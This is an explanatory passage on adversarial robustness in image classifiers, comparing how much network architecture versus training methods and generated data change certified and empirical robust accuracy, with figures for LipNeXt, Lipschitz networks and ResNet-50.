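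No study has cleanly separated the effects of architecture and training on robust accuracy, but results for Lipschitz networks allow a good estimate for certified accuracy. *LipNeXt* lists results for seven earlier layer designs, all trained on CIFAR-10 with generated images in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters. Their certified accuracy at an l2 perturbation size of 0.14 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, whereas adding generated images raised BRONet's by 7.7 points. One of the seven designs reached 77.7% in this comparison, up from 61.4% in its original, smaller network with older training.

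The number of parameters in LipNeXt networks also mattered more than their balance of depth and width. On 400 ImageNet classes, networks with a billion parameters had certified accuracies between 28.6% and 30.0% against perturbations of l2 size 1, whether they had 8 very wide layers or 128 narrow ones. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised its certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%.

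The differences between architectures vary more when robustness is tested with attacks rather than proven. Accuracy under attack typically differed by two or three percentage points among Cubuk and colleagues' accurate networks. A smoother activation function raised ResNet-50's accuracy by nine points, and the best of thousands of designs scored 17 points higher than a design chosen for clean accuracy. Adversarial training raised the same ResNet-50 from 0% to 26% with its original activation function. Paiton and colleagues measured decision boundaries and also found that training had a much larger effect than architecture.

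With training held fixed, choosing between reasonable modern architectures of similar size usually changes robust accuracy by a few percentage points, and occasionally by ten or more. Different training methods and data change it by tens of points. Lipschitz networks are the main case where architecture provides something training alone can't, a deterministic robustness guarantee that takes little compute. But they still need a training loss that widens the gaps between logits, because without it the guaranteed radius is close to zero.
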